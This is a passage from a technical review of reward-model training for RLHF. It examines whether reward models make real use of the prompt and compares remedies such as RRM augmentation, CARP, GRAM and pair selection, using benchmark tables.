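The gains over plain training are 9 to 10 points in all four rows, large compared with the standard deviations of 1 to 4 points. With the 8-billion-parameter model and the larger set, accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.81 on safety, from 0.78 to 0.89 on reasoning and from 0.50 to 0.59 on hard chat. Ordinary chat, which had little room to improve, rose from 0.93 to 0.96. We would expect at least one of these categories to suffer if the method had badly damaged sound general standards such as correctness.

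The details of the threshold made little difference. Mao and colleagues tried two clustering methods and two moving-average settings with the 8-billion-parameter model on SHP, and the average score stayed between 0.70 and 0.72. They reported results from the best-performing settings, but that choice could explain only a small part of a 9-point gain.

They also tested whether the reward models led to better policies, using direct preference optimization (DPO) and best-of-N sampling. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with and without the length correction, and MT-Bench scores for each of the two conversation turns.

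| Test | Plain | RRM | Small d first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected: DPO | 30.5% | 39.5% | 40.6% |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected: best of 4 | 33.2% | 35.3% | 38.5% |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected: best of 32 | 35.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected: DPO | 38.8% | 40.9% | 42.3% |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected: best of 4 | 42.5% | 38.4% | 45.0% |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected: best of 32 | 45.1% | 44.9% | 48.3% |
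| MT-Bench, first turn: DPO | 7.83 | 8.35 | 8.44 |
| MT-Bench, second turn: DPO | 6.51 | 7.46 | 8.03 |

The method improved every result over the plain reward model, and the gains were larger after the length correction. With DPO, the corrected win rate rose by 10.1 points and the uncorrected one by 3.5. It seems that more of the wins for the plain model's policy came from longer responses, so this is indirect evidence that the method weakened the length preference in a realistic setting.

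The advantage over RRM is less certain. For DPO, the differences in the corrected win rate and the first turn of MT-Bench are about as large as the variation between runs. The lead is clearer for best-of-N and for the second turn of MT-Bench. Better use of the prompt would help on the second turn, because follow-up questions often depend on the earlier conversation. But a generally better policy would also score higher there.

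None of these benchmarks tests how a reward model scores the same response under different prompts. The results show that the trained reward models rank responses better and produce better policies, but not how much of the improvement comes from a larger matching part.

### Would selecting hard pairs work as well?

If p is 1, d equals the whole reward gap. The program then trains on pairs the model ranks wrongly or only barely ranks correctly, whatever the reason. Selecting hard examples this way is an established technique. Mao and colleagues describe it as the obvious alternative and argue that splitting the gap is better, but they don't test it.

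The comparison matters because the simpler rule, selecting pairs by the whole gap, could explain much of the improvement. On the length-biased data, a model that prefers long responses tends to misrank pairs in which the shorter response was preferred. The simpler rule would also select these pairs, without scoring any response under another prompt.

The two rules can also agree when p is below 1. In the prompt swap by Mao and colleagues, the gaps under other prompts stayed centred on the original ones. For a pair like this, d is close to the whole gap whatever p is. In the opposite case, every gap might shrink to zero under a wrong prompt. With p = 0.5, d would then be half the whole gap, so ranking pairs by d or by the whole gap would give the same order. The rules differ only if gaps under other prompts vary between pairs in a way that the original gap doesn't predict.

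The invented pairs below show what happens then. Each rule trains on pairs below a threshold of 1. The last column gives each pair's weight in the gradient if the program uses that pair.

| Response-only gap | Matching gap | Whole gap | Select by d | Select by whole gap | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | −1 | train | train | 0.73 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | train | put back | 0.02 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | put back | train | 0.50 |
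| 3 | 1 | 4 | put back | put back | 0.02 |

The rules give different results for the second and third pairs. The choice of rule hardly matters for the second, because the Bradley-Terry loss gives almost no weight to a pair with a gap of 4. The practical difference therefore comes mostly from pairs like the third, where the response-only part is higher for the chosen response and the matching part is higher for the rejected one.

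Mao and colleagues argue for putting such pairs back because response-only features are easier to learn, so an update would probably widen the response-only gap and make the bias worse. But on these pairs the model's estimate of how well the responses fit the prompt is also wrong, and training on the label could help correct it. Which effect is stronger depends on the model and the data, so we can't determine it from the argument alone.

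Running the same training loop with the threshold on the whole gap would test this directly. It would also take less compute than the method, because the program wouldn't need to score responses under other prompts.

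## Do other training data or input formats make the model use the prompt?

Selecting pairs, as Mao and colleagues do, adds nothing to the preference data. Each pair still comes with one prompt, so scores that depend only on the response can still fit it. Other remedies add records that put the same responses under other prompts, change the target of the loss, or change the model's input. Most of them raise benchmark accuracy, but accuracy can rise because the model relies less on length or formatting, even if it uses the prompt no more than before.

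### Adding responses from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, make a causal argument for changing the data. They trace a judge's preference to a contextual signal S, which depends on the prompt and both responses, and an artefact A, which depends on the responses alone. These correspond roughly to the gaps in m and g. Suppose the judge prefers the first response with probability

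σ(aS + bA).

If A always equals 2S in the data, then a = 2 and b = 0 give the same probabilities as a = 0 and b = 1, so no amount of such data can show whether the judge relies on the signal or the artefact. The relation is less exact in real data, but the two are still hard to separate when both responses are on topic and never appear under another prompt.

To separate them, Liu and colleagues shuffle the data set twice and add the responses from two other records to each prompt's own two. Each prompt then has six responses, which form 15 pairs.

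| Pair | Number per prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses belong to the prompt | 1 | the judge's original choice |
| One belongs to the prompt, one is borrowed | 8 | the prompt's own response wins |
| Both are borrowed | 6 | tie |

The 14 added labels need no new judgments. Even the response that the judge originally rejected is labeled as better than the borrowed responses, because the method assumes it is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt.

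Over the whole set, each response wins four mixed pairs under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. A scorer that ignores the prompt therefore can't do better than chance on these pairs, as in the balanced data set described earlier.

Each original pair also appears as a tie under two wrong prompts. A scorer that ignores the prompt gives the pair the same gap all three times. Each tie counts as half a win, so the chosen response wins two thirds of the comparisons, and the loss is lowest at a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. A scorer that uses the prompt can keep a large gap under the right prompt and no gap under the wrong ones. The ties therefore discourage the fixed gaps that Mao and colleagues saw when they swapped prompts.

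The actual training set was less balanced. Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and added more. They checked a random half of the added pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million added pairs, roughly a third of those checked.

Their reward model also differs from a plain Bradley-Terry scorer because it reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts which is better. Lu and colleagues later adapted the method to a Bradley-Terry scorer by penalising the squared reward gap on ties, and trained it on 70,000 pairs from the same collection. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent for models with 9 billion parameters.

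| Experiment | Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, joint reading | Original pairs | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, joint reading | With added pairs | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | Original pairs | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| Lu and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | With added pairs | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 84.4 |

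Hard chat improved in both experiments, but safety and reasoning moved in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues had warned about safety because, under their rules, an unsafe response can win by being on topic, and a safe and an unsafe borrowed response are labeled a tie. Both labels weaken the model's preference for safe responses regardless of the prompt, which it should keep. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering the added pairs with a separate safety model.

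The effect on policies was larger. With direct preference optimization, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, while the average response shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. The win rate was still 51.7% without the ties, although they are the labels that most directly discourage a fixed gap. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that adding responses from other prompts is effective.

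To test whether the method weakens shortcuts, Liu and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added it at random to candidate responses for best-of-N selection. The model trained with the added pairs selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. This is good evidence that it relied less on a feature of the response alone, but it doesn't show that the model got better at judging which response suits a prompt.

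### What an off-topic response can't teach

A scorer can satisfy all of these labels by checking whether each response is on topic and ranking the on-topic ones in a fixed order. For example, it could give every off-topic response 0 points, and give "Canberra." 5, "Bonjour." 4 and "Sydney." 3 whenever they are on topic.

| Prompt | Label | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra. over Sydney. | 2 | 0.127 |
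| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney. over Bonjour. | 3 | 0.049 |
| Translate "good morning" into French. | Bonjour. over Canberra. | 4 | 0.018 |
| Translate "good morning" into French. | Canberra. and Sydney. tie | 0 | 0.693 |
| Which Australian city hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics? | Sydney. over Canberra. | −2 | 2.127 |

The first four rows show the kinds of record in the RRM training set. The scorer fits them all, since 0.693 is the lowest possible loss for a tie. Only the last row, where the same two responses are on topic but the label is reversed, shows that its ranking is fixed.

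Random shuffling rarely brings together two prompts on the same subject. If the Olympics question were given both responses from the question about the capital, the rules would label them a tie, even though "Sydney." is correct.

More off-topic pairs wouldn't help much either. Once the scorer rates the on-topic response 4 points above the off-topic one, the pair's weight in the gradient is only 0.018. Many public reward models already separate on-topic from off-topic responses well, but they do much worse on RMGAP, where every response is on topic.

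Prompts that differ only in a detail should teach the model more than random ones. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method by Shen and colleagues, Contrast Instructions, that swaps in a similar prompt or response instead of a random one. Pitis and colleagues also reversed the label. These labels take more work, because a person or a language model has to decide which response suits the new prompt. The new prompts also have to cover many kinds of request, unlike the two sentences about length that Mao and colleagues appended.

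### Rewarding responses that reveal the prompt

Lu and colleagues keep the original pairs but change the training target. Their method, CARP, uses the decoder described earlier, which predicts a numerical representation of the prompt from the response.

Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reads the response. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features with only a few active, keeps the 192 strongest. A linear decoder uses these to predict the hidden state that Llama computes at the end of the prompt. The training data contain 20,000 prompts with four responses each, mostly from different language models. Because the decoder has to predict the same hidden state from all four responses, the style of any one response helps it little.

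The squared prediction error, s(x, y), is low when the response reveals the prompt well. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(d − k[s(x, y⁻) − s(x, y⁺)]).

This is a margin loss, with a larger margin when the chosen response reveals the prompt better than the rejected one. If r(x, y) minimises the plain loss, then r(x, y) − k × s(x, y) minimises this one. Writing p(x) for the prompt's representation and q(y) for the decoder's prediction, the error splits into

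s(x, y) = |p(x)|² + |q(y)|² − 2 p(x) · q(y).

The first term depends only on the prompt and cancels from the gap, the second depends only on the response, and the third depends on both. So the new target changes the matching part, which a penalty on length alone needn't do. But this addition measures whether the response is about the same things as the prompt, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a response can score well on it and still be factually wrong.

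The correction is surprisingly strong. For the 9-billion-parameter model, k is 64,000, so a difference of 0.0001 between the two errors shifts the margin by 6.4 points. For a pair with a gap of 2, the plain pair weight is 0.12. That shift raises the weight to 0.99 if the chosen response has the lower error and lowers it to 0.0002 if it has the higher one. In the paper's example, the errors of two versions of the same answer about tacos differ by 0.0054, which would shift the margin by 346 points.

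If all these figures use the same scale, the method works mostly as a filter. It gives nearly full weight to pairs whose chosen response has the lower error and almost none to most of the others. This weighting starts in the second of the two passes over the data, since the first uses the plain loss.

The filter needs an exception for refusals, which can look off topic next to a harmful answer. If the chosen response's error is more than 0.005 higher than the rejected one's, as it is in about 7% of pairs, the pair gets the plain loss. Raising this limit to 1 practically removes the exception, and the 2-billion-parameter model's safety accuracy was then 65.7%, compared with 83.2% for plain training. With the limit at 0, no pair loses weight, and the RewardBench average was 76.6%, the same as with the chosen limit. The benefit therefore seems to come from giving more weight to pairs whose chosen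 response reveals the prompt, rather than from giving less weight to the rest.

At 9 billion parameters, CARP averaged 85.4% on RewardBench, compared with 83.1% for the plain loss and 84.4% for the adapted RRM. At 2 billion, CARP averaged 76.6%, and the other two each averaged 75.5%. However, RRM beat CARP at the smaller size, 75.5% to 74.5%, when every test pair counted equally. CARP was less accurate on safety than the plain loss at both sizes.

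In a more relevant test, Lu and colleagues had a language model lengthen helpful responses in two ways, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly from it. The plain 9-billion-parameter model scored the on-topic version higher in 50.0% of cases, and the CARP model in 64.2%. For the smaller models, the figures were 39.8% and 56.4%.

This suggests that CARP makes a model more sensitive to the subject of the prompt. But the test changes only the response, not the prompt, so the model could instead have learned to give rambling responses lower scores. In the paper's example, the drifting answer about the Kardashians' fame adds musings on social media and ends by asking the reader questions. A judge might mark this down under almost any prompt. Scoring both versions under a prompt about social media would help separate these explanations.

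*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the hidden state into "causal" factors, which the scoring head can read, and "non-causal" factors for attributes such as length and sycophancy. A second head tries to predict the reward from the non-causal factors, and reversed gradients train the network to make that harder. The method reduced length and sycophancy biases in the paper's analyses. However, the causal factors only have to be sufficient for predicting the reward, so they can include features of the response alone, such as correct grammar, and the method doesn't by itself make the model use the prompt.

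### Reading both responses together

A reward model that reads the prompt and both responses in one sequence can compute the gap directly from all three texts, instead of subtracting two separate scores. This lets it compare a claim in one response with the other response, and represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

A model that reads both responses together can still ignore the prompt. When each pair of responses occurs with only one prompt in the training data, a function of the two responses alone can fit every label. Joint reading makes the responses easier to compare but doesn't remove this weakness in the data. The RMGAP results are consistent with this, since Qwen3-235B read all four responses together and did no better than the best model that scored each response separately.

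*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) combines joint reading with training that requires the prompt. In the first stage, the model learns to write two responses to each prompt, without preference labels. In the second stage, it reads a prompt with two responses and predicts "A" or "B" for the better one. This prediction uses the Bradley-Terry loss, where the gap is the difference between the network's raw outputs for the two letters. *GRAM* also smooths the labels by 10%, which gives the gap a finite target of 2.2.

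The table compares 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same preference data. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | New pairs from the training source | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, Bradley-Terry loss | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| Joint reading | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| Joint reading, smoothed labels | 67.9 | 80.7 |
| GRAM: first stage added | 70.4 | 85.1 |

Reading the prompt and response together did worse on familiar data but better on RewardBench, and the first stage improved both results. Learning to write a response from the prompt could strengthen the features that connect prompt and response, or it could only teach the model what such responses look like.

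An experiment with summaries does not rule out either explanation. Wang and colleagues trained each model on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries. Accuracy was 67.4% when the first-stage data contained no summaries, 71.6% when it contained some and 74.7% when it contained only summaries. An ordinary reward model without a first stage reached 56.5%. Repeating the first stage with the prompts shuffled among the responses would show how much of the gain comes from pairing each response with its own prompt.

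Reading two responses together has drawbacks. The model's preference can depend on which response comes first, so GRAM runs each comparison in both orders and averages the probabilities. If a response wins with probability 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its score is 0.65. The score also depends on the other response, so to score a single response, the model first has to generate another one as a reference.

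*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before choosing between two responses. (The paper also uses the abbreviation RRM, but its method is unrelated to the added pairs.) In reinforcement learning, the model receives +1 for picking the right response and −1 for picking the wrong one. It is instructed to consider fidelity to the user's request, among other criteria, but reasoning that never mentions the prompt earns the same reward if the choice is right.

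DirectJudge, a control in the paper, uses the same base models, training data and input but produces no written reasoning. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct verdict | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| 7B, reasoning first | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| 32B, direct verdict | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
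| 32B, reasoning first | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

The clear gains are in the reasoning category, where working through a problem helps find errors. Accuracy on hard chat barely changed in the smaller model and fell by 4 points in the larger one. We would expect it to have improved too if the main effect were better use of the prompt.

Pairwise verdicts also take a lot of compute for best-of-N. A separate scorer needs 32 passes to choose among 32 responses. A knockout tournament needs 31 comparisons and a full round robin needs 496, and the model has to write out its reasoning for each comparison.

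Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, avoid this by scoring all the responses in one pass. Their model handles text, images and video. It reads the prompt followed by every response, with a marker between them, and computes a score from the hidden state at the end of each response. The loss is the negative logarithm of

exp(score of the best response) / sum of exp(score) over all responses.

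This is the Bradley-Terry loss when there are two responses. Scoring four responses together was up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring them separately, because the model only had to process the image or video once.

Because of the causal mask, each response in this comparison can attend only to the ones before it. Yang and colleagues shuffle the order during training to discourage a preference for any position, but the score of whichever response comes first still can't take the others into account.

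They compared joint and separate scoring with two base models of 4 billion parameters. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was higher with joint scoring, rising from 54.0% to 64.8% for Molmo2 and from 63.0% to 65.1% for Qwen3-VL. With Qwen3-VL, though, separate scoring was 2 to 4 points better on the three benchmarks that compare pairs of responses about images, while joint scoring was better on video and on choosing the best of four responses. About a third of the training records ranked more than two responses, so the loss changed along with the input, and these results don't isolate the effect of reading the responses together. They also don't show whether the model gained from using the prompt or from comparing the responses with each other.

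### Training the scores at earlier tokens

Nikulkov keeps the usual input and changes where the model learns to give a score. If r_k is the output after response token k and r_K is the final score, his method adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss:

a × Σ (r_k − r_K)² + b × Σ (r_k − r_{k+1})².

The first pulls every earlier output towards the final score, and the second pulls it towards the next output. Training treats the later output in each bracket as fixed, so the earlier outputs move towards the final score without pulling it towards them. With enough data, each output should approach the average final score of responses that begin the same way.

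The penalties greatly raised accuracy halfway through the responses without lowering final accuracy, which in the 32-billion-parameter model was 93.5% without them and 93.6% with them. The halfway gain was much smaller in some small models. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, for example, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 57.6%.

The penalties don't add any information about whether the final score is right. If that score ignores the prompt, the earlier outputs are trained to predict a score that ignores the prompt, but they may still depend on the prompt themselves. Suppose the final score only rewards length. A response will probably be longer if the prompt asks for an essay than if it asks for a definition, so after the first few words, the output should be higher for the essay. An early output that changes with the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the final score uses the prompt.

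The method could still help researchers find where the prompt matters. Nikulkov scored a response that listed eleven Fibonacci numbers when the prompt asked for the first ten. The score fell as the response continued past the tenth number. Scoring the same response under a prompt that asks for eleven would show whether the score fell because of the number in the prompt or because the model gives longer lists lower scores in general.

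Nikulkov also reports that the larger models improved on RewardBench 2, especially in its safety and focus categories. The gains in focus could reflect closer attention to the request, but showing this would require a comparison across prompts.

### Which remedies have evidence of prompt use?

For each remedy, the table lists the result that comes closest to testing whether the model uses the prompt. The studies used different models and tests, so the remedies can't be ranked by these numbers.

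| Remedy | What it changes | Most relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels (Pitis and colleagues) | Adds a context that reverses the preference | 98.5% correct with the context, about 51% without it |
| RRM (Liu and colleagues) | Adds off-topic responses and ties | Selected a planted phrase less often |
| Selecting pairs by d (Mao and colleagues) | Chooses which pairs update the model | Estimated matching gaps grew in small models |
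| CARP (Lu and colleagues) | Sets a margin by how well the response reveals the prompt | Preferred on-topic to drifting text in 64.2% of cases, up from 50.0% |
| Regression on ratings | Replaces choices with ratings | Wrong prompts lowered scores by 2.8 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for Bradley-Terry |
| PRISM and DynaCF | Weaken surface features | DynaCF reached 50.0% on pairs where style misleads, up from 41.3% |
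| Sum-to-zero penalty (Hong and colleagues) | Restrains the scores during training | Ranked responses to new prompts slightly better |
| Joint reading | Shows the model all the responses at once | Qwen3-235B did no better than separate scorers on RMGAP |
| Scores at earlier tokens (Nikulkov) | Trains outputs before the last token | Penalised an eleventh number after a request for ten |

The results for CARP and regression mainly concern relevance. The results for RRM, PRISM and DynaCF concern shortcuts, which can weaken without the matching part getting stronger. The evidence is clearest for reversed labels, because the model has to switch its choice between the same two responses when the context changes.

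Even that result has a narrow scope. GPT-4 Turbo created the training and test records in the same way, so the model may have learned to follow contexts of that form without making more use of ordinary prompts. On Preference Bench, which doesn't reverse its labels, the same training barely changed the model's accuracy when it was given the context.
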